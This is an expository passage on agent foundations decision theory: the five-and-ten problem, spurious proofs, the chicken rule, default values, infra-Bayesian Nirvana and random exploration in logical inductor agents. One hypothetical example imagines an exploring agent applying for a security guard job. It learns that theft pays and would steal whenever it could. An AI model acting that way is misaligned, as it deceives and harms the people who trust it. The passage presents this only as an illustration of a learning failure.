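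Acting on the shortest proofs is also unsafe. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that tries short proofs first does take the $10 in their simple universe, where it is very easy to prove what each bill is worth. But suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof gets longer because it has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it relies on the agent's not taking the $10 and can skip the calculation. In a complicated world, the agent may well find the spurious proof first. Slepnev points out that if the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the better action by luck.

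As with probabilities, a spurious proof can make an option look too bad, but it cannot lead a sound agent to take an option by making it look too good. The GreaterWrong entry describes an agent that reasons as follows: I will never choose the $5, a false statement implies anything, so choosing the $5 implies an enormous utility, and therefore I should choose it. If the agent then took the $5, its theory would have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do.

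### Modest goals and partial certainty

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to comparing an action with those the agent does not take. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves a fixed goal. If the goal is a utility of at least 7, the agent cannot be misled into taking the $5. It would first have to prove that if it takes the $5, it gets at least 7. Taking the $5 would then make that sentence false, which is impossible if the agent's theory is sound. The agent relies only on a claim about the action it takes, so the condition in its "if" sentence is true.

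However, someone must choose the goal well, because an agent with a goal of at least 4 would accept either bill. Fallenstein also considers a more realistic design, an agent with a fallback action that it abandons only if it can prove that some alternative is better. Suppose the fallback is to take the $10. The agent may prove that the $5 yields 5 and, spuriously, that the $10 yields 1. It then takes the $5, which makes the claim about the $10 vacuously true. So agents that only try to improve on a default, rather than find the best action, have the problem too.

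Another proposal is to make the agent less certain of its situation. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent which is 95% certain that it faces a five-and-ten problem can have the usual problem within that 95%. Suppose it has proved S for the five-and-ten case, and values both bills correctly in the remaining 5% of cases. Its expected utilities are

take $5: 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 5

take $10: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

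The agent takes the $5, so a proof of S would still lead it to act in a way that makes S true, and Löb's theorem applies as before. The agent is uncertain about its surroundings, but the argument needs only a predictable link between the proof and the agent's choice.

### The trader whose bets never lose

Since real reasoners cannot prove everything, an agent might do better to learn from experience what its actions lead to. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that the five-and-ten problem reappears for such an agent. The agent gets its probabilities from a logical inductor, a market in logical sentences that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. It faces a new choice every day, and its utility is the number of dollars divided by 10, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. On day n it gets the expected utility given each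 choice from the market, takes the $5 if its expected utility is higher, and otherwise takes the $10.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads such an agent to settle on the $5, though one would hope it learns to take the $10. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day, it uses that money to hold the expected utility conditional on taking the $5 at about 0.5, and the expected utility conditional on taking the $10 at about 0. The agent sees these prices and takes the $5.

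The trader can keep this up because of how conditional bets work. To bet on B on condition that A happens, at a price of r, a trader buys one share in "A and B" and sells r shares in A. At the market's own conditional price this costs nothing to set up, since

Pr(A and B) − r × Pr(A) = 0 when r = Pr(B | A)

If A and B both happen, the trader gains 1 − r. If A happens without B, the trader loses r. If A does not happen, all the shares are worthless and no money changes hands.

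Here A is "the agent takes the $10 today" and B is "today's utility is 1", and the rich trader bets against B at a price near zero. If the agent took the $10, the trader would lose nearly the full dollar on each bet. The trader's prices keep the agent from taking the $10, so the trader never suffers that loss. It also loses nothing on its bets about the $5, which are accurate, so it can do the same the next day.

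Other traders may correctly bet that the $10 is worth more, but they have too little money to move the price, and they cannot make more because the market cancels their bets too. The market therefore meets the standard of a logical inductor even though its price for the better option stays wrong forever. That standard guarantees good predictions about things the market eventually settles, and the market never settles a bet on an action the agent does not take.

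Organisations that use markets to make decisions face a related risk. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm on certain decision markets, in which a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the market to select a worse option. Garrabrant's trader, by contrast, only has to avoid losing money.

In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat concedes that such a trader is a worst case. Researchers consider hostile traders because they find it hard to work out in detail how a logical inductor behaves. Eisenstat expects problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but calls this a difficult question. Garrabrant's result shows that the theory permits the lock-in, but not how often a typical logical inductor would fall into it.

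Eisenstat also replies that this particular example can be solved by requiring the market's prices to respect the logical relations between sentences and to give probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved. The example's definition of utility makes it easy to prove "if the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1". Once this sentence has probability 1, the combination "the agent takes the $10 and its utility is not 1" must have a price of zero. Any positive price on taking the $10 then comes entirely from cases where the utility is 1, so the conditional expected utility is 1 however small that price is. The rich trader can no longer push the expected utility down, and the agent takes the $10.

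The solution works only where the agent can prove what its actions lead to. Eisenstat explains that the purpose of using a logical inductor was to handle decisions where the agent cannot find such proofs, at least with the computing power available, and has to generalise from past cases. Suppose the value of the second bill depends on a calculation too long to finish in time. Then no theorem guarantees that its price is accurate, and the rich trader can set the price again. Eisenstat thinks this is a different kind of problem that will need new ideas.

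Another commenter, William_S, suggests giving money to traders who bet on every action, so that the market always gives each action some minimum probability. Eisenstat answers that this would not cost the rich trader anything. Its bets on the $10 are void unless the agent takes the $10, whatever the market probability, so the agent must sometimes actually take it. Random exploration is based on this idea, and Garrabrant describes the chicken rule as the corresponding fix for agents that search for proofs.

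## Newcomb's problem with a proof oracle: the chicken rule

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5 because PA can prove that it will not take the $10, and any claim about what taking the $10 would bring then follows. One remedy is to prevent such a proof by having the agent immediately take any option it can prove it will not take. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Taking the option would make the proof's conclusion false, so a theory that proves only truths cannot contain such a proof.

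In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) built an agent around the rule and showed that the agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov came up with the basic idea together. Nesov had formulated the rule in April 2011, for agents without an oracle, as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

### The agent and its two lemmas

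A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this for every program, but the device is useful for defining an ideal agent. An agent with a halting oracle can find out whether PA proves a given sentence by asking the oracle about a program that goes through all PA proofs in turn and stops only if it finds a proof of that sentence. An earlier design searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the decision problem determined what that length should be.

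In Slepnev's version, Newcomb's problem is a program that runs the agent twice, once to predict its choice and once to carry it out. The agent outputs 1 to take only the closed box and 2 to take both.

```
U():
    if A() = 1:  closed = 1,000,000     (the prediction)
    otherwise:   closed = 0
    if A() = 1:  return closed          (the choice)
    otherwise:   return closed + 1,000
```

The agent knows the code of both programs and works in three steps:

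1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev's proof that the agent takes one box depends on two lemmas. One is that PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". These two implications follow from the code of U alone.

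The other lemma is that PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA also proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42". Then A() = 1 would imply that 42 equals 1,000,000, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent therefore finds a utility of 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so it takes one box.

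### A threat that is never carried out

The same reasoning shows that step 1 never determines the agent's action. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would take it and make the theorem false. PA is sound, so it has no false theorems, and the agent always moves on to step 2. The rule still matters because it limits what PA can prove about the agent.

Since the agent takes one box, "A() ≠ 2" is true, but PA cannot prove it. Slepnev's argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove, so only someone who trusts PA can use the argument to work out what the agent will do. The agent needs an oracle because PA would prove "A() ≠ 2" if A were an ordinary program that halts. PA cannot reproduce the oracle's answers in this way, so the oracle keeps determinism, in Slepnev's words, "just out of the formal system's reach".

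If PA does not prove A() ≠ a, then adding the axiom "A() = a" to PA does not lead to a contradiction. The rule thus gives the agent a consistent theory of what happens under each action, including those it will reject. This is the logical counterpart of giving every option a positive probability. In the theory where the Newcomb agent takes both boxes, however, it does so because PA has proved that it won't. This oddity matters in the Troll Bridge problem.

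Nesov at first thought that this might solve a long-standing problem about reasoning from false suppositions, but soon found it less interesting. One could get much the same result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse. However, this requires first finding every place where the agent appears in the universe, which was part of the problem.

Slepnev's agent takes the action that PA proves to be best, if there is one. When PA cannot prove what some action leads to, the agent gives up in step 2. A commenter suggested treating such actions as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but did not want to call the resulting choice optimal. PA often cannot prove what an action leads to in games between players with different payoffs or different code, and Slepnev had no good solution for those games.

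### Default values and true values

Benson-Tilsen asked whether an agent without the chicken rule could do as well if it searched for proofs in a suitable order. The agent has a finite number of actions and, for each action, a list of possible utilities in a fixed order. It goes down each list and asks the oracle whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this utility". It records the first utility for which the answer is yes, then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The agent knows its own code, including the order of the lists.

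Two numbers for each action determine what the agent does. The true value u is the utility the action really leads to, and the default value f is the utility at the top of its list.

The agent always records either u or f. PA proves the correct conditional, so the search goes no further than u. If it stops before u, PA has proved two different utilities for the same action, so it also proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every conditional about taking the action, including the first on the list, so the search must have stopped at f.

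One action dominates another if both its true value and its default value are higher than the other action's default value:

k dominates i if u(k) > f(i) and f(k) > f(i)

An action is safe if it dominates every action with a higher true value and no action with a lower true value dominates it. (If two values are equal, the agent favours the higher-numbered action, and the definitions treat its value as the larger.) Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

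Suppose the two bills have the following values.

| Action | True value u | Default value f |
|---|---|---|
| take the $5 | 5 | 1 |
| take the $10 | 10 | 0 |

Taking the $5 dominates taking the $10, because 5 and 1 are both greater than 0. Taking the $5 is safe, because no action is worse and it dominates the only better action, taking the $10. Taking the $10 is not safe, because a worse action dominates it, so the agent takes the $5.

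The reason is again Löb's theorem. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would record the default of 0 for the $10. It would record either 1 or 5 for the $5, and both are more than 0, so it would not take the $10. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves that the agent does not take the $10.

Domination involves two comparisons because PA cannot rule out that the agent will record the default for the $5. The argument therefore works only if the default is also greater than 0.

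If we swap the two defaults, so that the $5 has a default of 0 and the $10 a default of 1, the agent takes the $10. PA then proves that the agent will not take the $5, and the agent records a spurious but harmless 0 for it. But an unlucky order of defaults can lead to the worst choice. With bills of $3, $5 and $10 and defaults of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, taking the $3 dominates both other actions, so the agent takes it.

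### Why only the highest defaults are safe

Now let every list begin with ∞, a symbol that counts as greater than any number. No true value exceeds ∞, so neither action dominates the other. Taking the $5 is no longer safe, because it does not dominate the better action. Taking the $10 is safe, because no action is better and the worse one does not dominate it, so the agent takes the $10.

An infinite default has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $5, it would also prove "if the agent takes the $5, it gets ∞". The agent would record ∞ for taking the $5 and then take an action for which it had recorded ∞. Since no action leads to ∞, PA would have proved something false about the action the agent took. A sound theory cannot prove anything false, so the agent records only true values.

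A finite default is sometimes high enough. If the true values are 5 and 10 and both bills have a default of 6, the agent takes the $10, because 5 is less than 6. But a designer who does not know the true values cannot rely on this. Suppose one action has a default of 8 and another a default of 6. If the first turns out to be worth 7 and the second 100, the agent takes the first, which dominates the second because 7 and 8 are both greater than 6.

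Benson-Tilsen's corollary generalises this example. If a designer knows only which actions and utilities are possible, the only search orders that guarantee the best action are those in which every list starts with ∞ or with the highest possible utility, where one exists. If the lowest default were below some possible utility, another action's true value might be that utility. That other action would then dominate the action with the lowest default, and the agent would never take the dominated action, however good it was.

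The corollary assumes that PA is sound and that the agent has an oracle for what PA proves. It also assumes that the universe is what Benson-Tilsen calls behavioural, meaning that the utility depends only on the agent's action and not on how it reached its decision. Finally, the universe must be transparent, meaning that PA can prove what each action leads to. The Newcomb program meets both conditions because it depends only on the agent's output. A universe that gave agents less utility for containing the chicken rule would not be behavioural.

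*New report* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of the result, describes playing chicken as the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour "for this class of simple agents". Other kinds of agent can avoid the problem. Benson-Tilsen notes that in a behavioural universe, an agent could find the value of an action by considering some other program that takes it. This would give the right answers without the chicken rule. The aim, however, was to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves, and such an agent has to reason about what follows from its own output. Slepnev's agent likewise has to find its copies in the universe for itself.

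Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the chicken rule either, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

### Searching from the best outcome down

Some later agents have no separate chicken rule. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein return to the proof search that runs from the best outcome down to the worst. This procedure gave the wrong result for the program that always outputs Low, but it works when an agent applies it to its own choice.

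Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent starts with the outcome 3 and finds no proof that either action leads to it. It then moves on to 2 and finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, because the copy will do the same, so it cooperates.

If PA is sound, it does not prove that the agent does not defect, so spurious proofs cannot arise from such a theorem. Suppose PA did prove it. PA would then also prove "if the agent defects, it gets 3", and the search would end at 3. If the agent defected as a result, the theorem that it does not defect would be false. If it cooperated, it would be because PA had proved that cooperating leads to 3, which is also false. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, in general, either the agent gets the best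 possible outcome or PA does not prove of any action that the agent will not take it. Searching from best to worst amounts to giving every action the highest possible default, so this agent satisfies Benson-Tilsen's condition.

Slepnev (2017), writing as cousin_it in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, uses an even simpler procedure. The agent lists every action-outcome pair for which PA proves that the action leads to the outcome, then takes the action paired with the best outcome. A spurious proof that a rejected action leads to something bad no longer matters, because if PA can prove this from the fact that the agent does not take the action, it can also prove that the action leads to the best possible outcome.

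Slepnev states this agent in provability logic, a formal language for statements about what PA can prove. Fallenstein explains the translation from programs to formulas in the tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic*. Adapted to the two bills, it works as follows. Let a stand for "the agent takes the $10" and u for "the agent gets 10". The agent takes the $10 if PA proves that this leads to 10, and otherwise takes the $5. The universe pays 10 if the agent takes the $10. In symbols, with ↔ for "if and only if":

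a ↔ □(a → u)

u ↔ a

Replacing u with a in the first formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves the tautology a → a, so the right side is true. Hence a is true, and the agent takes the $10. A mechanical procedure can solve any system of formulas of this kind, so an ordinary computer can work out what an agent with an oracle would do.

In the comments on Slepnev's post, Fallenstein points out that some spurious conditionals can still be proved. Suppose 10 is the highest possible utility, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10. PA can then prove that the agent takes the $10, and hence that taking the $5 would lead to 10. This is harmless because the agent gets the best outcome anyway. Fallenstein's corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious conditionals.

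In the same discussion, Slepnev remarks that the chicken rule is gone and that he can no longer remember why it was needed. Fallenstein answers that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility per action, and that the alternative was probably not obvious at the time. Demski thinks the new agent still has a sort of chicken rule, even without an explicit instruction. If the agent could prove that it will not take some action, it could also prove that the action has an arbitrarily good outcome, and it would then want to take it.

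### Unlimited reward for departing from the assumed policy

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, uses infinite reward in a similar way. An episode of the podcast AXRP (2021) introduces it as a theory for agents whose environment may be outside the hypotheses they can consider, or may simulate what they will do. In the simplest case, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The agent values each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, and adopts the policy with the highest value.

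In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, Kosoy and Appel (2020) apply this to problems in which the environment depends on the agent's policy. They replace such an environment with a set of environments, one for each policy, each defined on the assumption that the agent follows that policy. If the agent acts differently, it reaches a state they call Nirvana, which ends the history and brings infinite reward. Newcomb's problem then has two environments.

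| Policy the environment assumes | Agent takes only the closed box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | ∞ |
| take both boxes | ∞ | $1,000 |
| *Lowest value* | *$1,000,000* | *$1,000* |

The agent takes only the closed box. For either choice, the lowest value comes from the environment whose assumption was correct, so the infinite rewards never affect the decision. Kosoy and Appel prove that this works for any single environment that depends on the agent's policy, as long as changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect now. In every such case, the agent adopts a policy that updateless policy selection would recommend. They say the five-and-ten problem "falls immediately".

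An alternative is a finite reward of 1 at every later step, which is mathematically neater but sometimes too weak. Suppose the environment relies on a wrong assumption about what the agent would do in a situation that arises with probability 0.001. A reward of 1 for proving the assumption wrong adds only 0.001 to the agent's expected utility. If the assumption lowers the agent's expected utility by more than that elsewhere, the environment may still have the lowest value, and the agent will then base its decision on a false prediction.

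Even an infinite reward can't influence the agent's choice if the agent would receive it only in a situation that has probability zero. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a perfect predictor fills the large box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the large box full, will leave the small one. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the agent never sees a full box and can't prove the prediction wrong. Kosoy and Appel handle such cases by letting Nirvana have a probability that is smaller than any positive real number but not zero.

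Like the infinite default, Nirvana is a reward that the agent never receives. But Slepnev's agent derives the values of rejected options from the code of a universe that contains the agent, while the infra-Bayesian agent starts with a separate environment for each policy, so it never has to condition on adopting a policy that it is sure to reject. Someone has to supply those environments, which already specify what would happen under each policy. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that their treatment of these problems is "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. Whether an agent could learn that hypothesis is a separate question, which they consider more interesting.

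### Brain scans and predictions

The chicken rule reacts to proofs about the agent's choice, but other facts may reveal the choice just as well. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing the bill with that number, and never at any other time. It will picture only one number, and a brain scan shows that this number is 5. If it took the $10, it would first have pictured a 10, which contradicts the scan. Any value for the $10 follows from this contradiction, although the agent has not proved anything about which bill it will take.

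A prediction can have the same effect. If the agent has seen its own scan and knows how the predictor in Newcomb's problem works, it may be able to prove that the predictor expects it to take both boxes. Supposing that it takes only one box again leads to a contradiction, because a reliable predictor would have expected that instead.

How much this matters depends on how thorough the agent is. If assuming that the agent takes the $10 leads to a contradiction, one more step proves that it does not take the $10. An agent with an oracle would find that this is provable, and the chicken rule would make it take the $10. Either the scan would then have been wrong, or the agent would have pictured one number and chosen the other. So a sound theory for such an agent cannot include both the result of the scan and the fact that the agent chooses what it pictures. The rule still works, but only if the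 agent lacks some true and easily available information about itself.

An agent without an oracle is worse off because it can examine only some proofs. It may use the contradiction to derive a low value for the $10 before it notices that it has also proved it won't take the $10. It then takes the $5 without breaking the rule. A designer could add further checks for pictures, predictions and other signs of the choice, but would have to think of every such sign.

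A more basic objection is that the chicken rule removes one source of contradictions without explaining what it means to suppose that the agent acts differently. It does not determine whether, if the agent had taken the $10, the scan would have shown a 10 or the agent would have pictured a 5 and taken the $10 anyway. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding question is whether the prediction would have been different if the agent had chosen differently, and the answer decides whether the agent should take one box or two.

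### From proofs to probabilities

An evidential agent needs a version of the chicken rule that uses probabilities. The obvious version is to immediately take any option that has probability zero. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Demski argues that the rule is still useful for evidential agents, even though agents that only search for proofs can do without it, because it would keep the probability of every option above zero.

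Benson-Tilsen warns that the rule may achieve less than this in a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, where an agent assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. To avoid paradox, the framework lets the agent know its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The rule may then guarantee only that each option has an infinitesimal probability, one that is above zero but smaller than every positive fraction.

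An infinitesimal probability helps somewhat, because the ratio of two infinitesimals can be an ordinary number. If a policy of paying has infinitesimal probability ε, and paying and losing $100 million has probability 0.996ε, the ratio is 0.996, as it was for the trading agent. But the agent has to calculate with the infinitesimals themselves, because rounding them to the nearest ordinary number makes both zero and the ratio 0/0 again.

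An exact test for probability zero also leads to a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Suppose an agent prefers the $10 but follows a rule: it takes the $5 if its probability of doing so is exactly zero, and otherwise takes the $10. If the probability is zero, the agent takes the $5, so the probability should have been 1. If the probability is above zero, the agent takes the $10, so the probability should have been zero. So an agent that knows its own code and calculates perfectly has no correct probability to assign.

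The version with proofs avoids this paradox because a sentence can be true without being provable. The agent does not take the $5, but PA does not prove this, so the rule does not apply. The chicken rule therefore depends on a limitation of PA that the ideal agent of probability theory does not share, since that agent is logically omniscient and gives probability 1 to every truth about its own output.

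Raising the threshold does not remove the paradox. If the agent takes the $5 whenever it assigns that action a probability below 1%, then any probability below 1% should have been 100%, and any other should have been 0%. The paradox goes away if the agent instead chooses at random, taking the $5 with a probability of 1% whatever it believes, because 1% is then the correct probability.

A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested that the agent reason as if every agent, itself included, had a small chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random, and consider what happens as this chance shrinks towards zero. Slepnev objected that this would work only if all copies of the agent were replaced together. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the program that predicts and the program that chooses each have an independent 2% chance of replacement, and that a replaced program picks either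 option with equal probability. If the agent normally takes both boxes, the predicting copy takes one box only 1% of the time, whatever the choosing copy does. Taking one box is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, while taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent keeps taking both. If the two programs are always replaced together, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and the agent takes it. Slepnev considered this perfect correlation unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the copies are separate players.

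## The cosmic ray and the security guard: random exploration over actions

If the trouble is that rejected options have probability zero, a designer might try to give each one a positive probability. Ordinary hardware seems to do this already, because a cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, can flip a bit in memory and change what a program does. Even an agent that knows its own code can therefore give every action some tiny probability. Each action then has a defined conditional expected utility, but that value may still be a bad guide to what the action would lead to.

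### A defined value that misleads

Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left of two paths. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but the agent would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it has made a mistake.

Demski and Garrabrant give no numbers, so the payoffs and arithmetic here are the author's own. Going left pays 5. Going right pays 10 if the agent does it on purpose and −100 if damage sends it there, and damage has probability d. An agent that otherwise always goes left will go right only when it is damaged, so

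E[U | right] = (−100 × d) / d = −100

The d cancels out, so the value is the same whether the probability of damage is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. The agent goes left, and experience supports its belief, because it is damaged and gets −100 whenever it does go right.

Now suppose the agent also goes right at random, with probability e, while it is undamaged. This is epsilon-exploration, with e as the epsilon. The conditional value becomes an average over the two ways of going right:

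E[U | right] = (10e − 100d) / (e + d)

This is greater than 5 if 10e − 100d > 5e + 5d, which simplifies to e > 21d. If d is 0.0001, the agent chooses as follows.

| Exploration probability e | E[U \| right] | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | left |
| 0.001 | 0 | left |
| 0.0021 | 5 | tie |
| 0.01 | 8.9 | right |

The threshold depends on how bad the accidents are. If damage led to −10,000 instead of −100, e would have to be more than 2,001 times d. A designer therefore has to make deliberate exploration much more common than accidents, instead of relying on the agent's natural unreliability.

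The cosmic ray example comes from an exchange with Nate Soares in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). In Soares's version, an agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray may make the agent do the opposite of what it would normally do, and it must then pay $1,000 for a hospital visit. The agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit it. An evidential agent calculates that taking the $100 would lose it $900 overall, so it takes the $1, which is consistent with what it knows about itself.

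Soares blames evidential decision theory itself. A causal agent would take the $100, because taking money does not attract cosmic rays, so the description could not be true of that agent. An evidential agent lets other people control it by telling it facts about itself. Exploration also makes the description false, because the agent sometimes takes the $100 without having been hit, but it does not change the evidential rule.

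Small probabilities also magnify errors. The 2018 essay *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem about efficient estimators in which the error of a conditional estimate grows as the condition becomes less likely. Suppose the agent goes right with probability 0.001, and its estimate of the numerator in the formula above is off by 0.01. Dividing by 0.001 makes the error 10, which is enough to reverse the choice.

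### An agent that cannot foresee its own exploration

Garrabrant adds exploration to the agent that uses a logical inductor's prices to choose between $5 and $10 every day. Without exploration, a rich trader could keep that agent choosing the $5 forever with bets that were never settled. The new agent works as follows, where P and E are the market's probabilities and expectations on day n.

```
A(n):
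    if P(A(n) = 5) < ε:                       return 5
    if P(A(n) = 10) < ε:                      return 10
    if E[U | A(n) = 5] > E[U | A(n) = 10]:    return 5
    otherwise:                                return 10
```

The first two lines are a chicken rule with a threshold. Such a rule is paradoxical for an agent that calculates perfectly, but not for a logical inductor, which only has to avoid unlimited losses to efficient traders.

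Suppose the agent prefers the $10, and consider the price of a share in "the agent takes the $5". If the price stayed clearly above ε, the agent would take the $10 every day, and a trader could keep selling shares that never paid out. If the price stayed below ε, the agent would take the $5 every day, and a trader could keep buying shares for less than ε that each paid $1. Both strategies would make unlimited profits, so the price must settle close to ε, sometimes just above it and sometimes just below, in a pattern that efficient traders cannot exploit. The agent therefore explores at times that look random to it, even though its program is deterministic.

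The rich trader loses its bets against the $10 each time the agent explores by taking it. If the trader kept the price down, these losses would eventually bankrupt it. The agent then learns that the $10 is better and takes it on all but a fraction ε of days. Strictly, Garrabrant guarantees only that the fraction of days on which the agent has taken the $5 keeps returning to about ε or less, so the fraction can be higher for long stretches.

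The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. If it knew that it explored every hundredth day, then on the other 99 days it would be certain it was not exploring, and the rejected bill would again have probability zero. The rich trader could bet against the $10 on those days only and never lose. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that can tell exploration days from other days may treat them as different cases and fail to apply what it learned on exploration days to the others. They suggest the rule that Garrabrant's agent follows, which is to take a different action if it is too sure of the one it will take.

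### What happens when an agent acts out of character

Exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action habitually. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that explores at random and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it.

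Stealing may turn out well when the agent does it as a random exploration. The interviewer may be unable to predict it, or may see no point in punishing a one-off theft. An agent that learns from such thefts will conclude that stealing has good results. But if it starts to steal whenever it has the chance, the interviewer will see that it is untrustworthy and will not hire it.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical example. A developer wants to know whether a self-driving car should drive carefully or more aggressively, and lets the car pick a style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day. In the experiment, careful driving prevents accidents and adds little to journey times, so the developer makes it the standard. Once these cars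 are common, other drivers learn that they rarely take risks, and start to cut them off and refuse them right of way. Journeys take much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety gain disappears. The paper cites reports of human drivers bullying timid self-driving cars in this way.

Garrabrant shows the same failure in a version of Newcomb's problem. Each day, the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. (Garrabrant divides the total by 1,000 to keep utility on a small scale.) The market is the predictor, and it has no more information than the agent. With ε at 1%, the amounts are as follows.

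| The agent's habit | Market's probability of the $5 | If it takes the $5 today | If it takes the $10 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| usually takes the $5 | 99% | $104 | $109 |
| usually takes the $10 | 1% | $6 | $11 |

The agent would earn the most, about $104 a day, by habitually taking the $5. But exploration only lets it compare the two amounts within a row, because the market price is set before anyone can know whether the agent will explore. In both rows, taking the $10 earns $5 more. An agent that usually takes the $5 therefore finds that it earns more on the rare occasions when it takes the $10, and it switches. As its habit changes, the market's probability of the $5 falls to 1%, and the agent ends up with about $11 a day.

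The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that is about as powerful as the agent and tries to copy its choice. Suppose both start by cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent fails to predict this and still cooperates, so the agent does better by defecting and learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too. Both are now worse off, but the agent still treats the opponent's prediction as independent of its action.

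A much stronger predictor would change the result. If it could predict each exploratory action, and the agent received $100 whenever the predictor expected it to take the $5, then taking the $5 would bring $105 and taking the $10 only $10. The agent would then learn from exploring to take the $5. So whether an agent learns to take one box or two in problems like Newcomb's can depend on whether the predictor can predict its random actions.

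Bell and colleagues prove a more general limit for a common kind of reinforcement learner, one that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows only p, the probability with which the agent takes one box. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

Suppose an agent takes one box with probability p. At every p, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. But the agent's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes one box.

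Bell and colleagues show that if such a learner explores forever and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that policy. This condition is a form of Jeffrey's ratifiability, and here only taking both boxes satisfies it. A learner that stops exploring could settle on taking one box, because its estimate for the action it never takes could stay wrong. For the same reason, it could settle on a bad action in some other problem. Exploration removes such false beliefs whether they keep the agent in a bad choice or a good one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes this limitation as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, instead of only learning the values of actions.

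*Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 essay, considers having the agent choose its exploration days with a pseudorandom rule that is easy for others to predict. This would show the agent what happens when it takes an action reliably, which is what it needs to know in Newcomb's problem. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, other players could foresee when it was going to cooperate and exploit it, so it would probably learn to defect. The agent could also easily predict the rule itself, which brings back the original problem with conditional expected utilities.

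### Exploring ever more rarely

An agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps making deliberate mistakes, however much it has learned. *Density zero exploration* describes a scheme, devised by Garrabrant, in which the rate shrinks towards zero, so that the agent explores on a vanishing share of its days.

The scheme has to satisfy two conditions that pull against each other. There must be enough exploration in total to bankrupt any trader that keeps betting against a good action. Yet the rate must tend to zero, so that the agent's behaviour approaches the best possible. A rate of 1/2ⁿ on day n meets the second condition but not the first, because

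1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

The agent can then expect to explore only once ever, and a rich enough trader can survive that. A rate of 1/n works better because, although it also tends to zero, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a trader that bets against the good action every day eventually loses everything.

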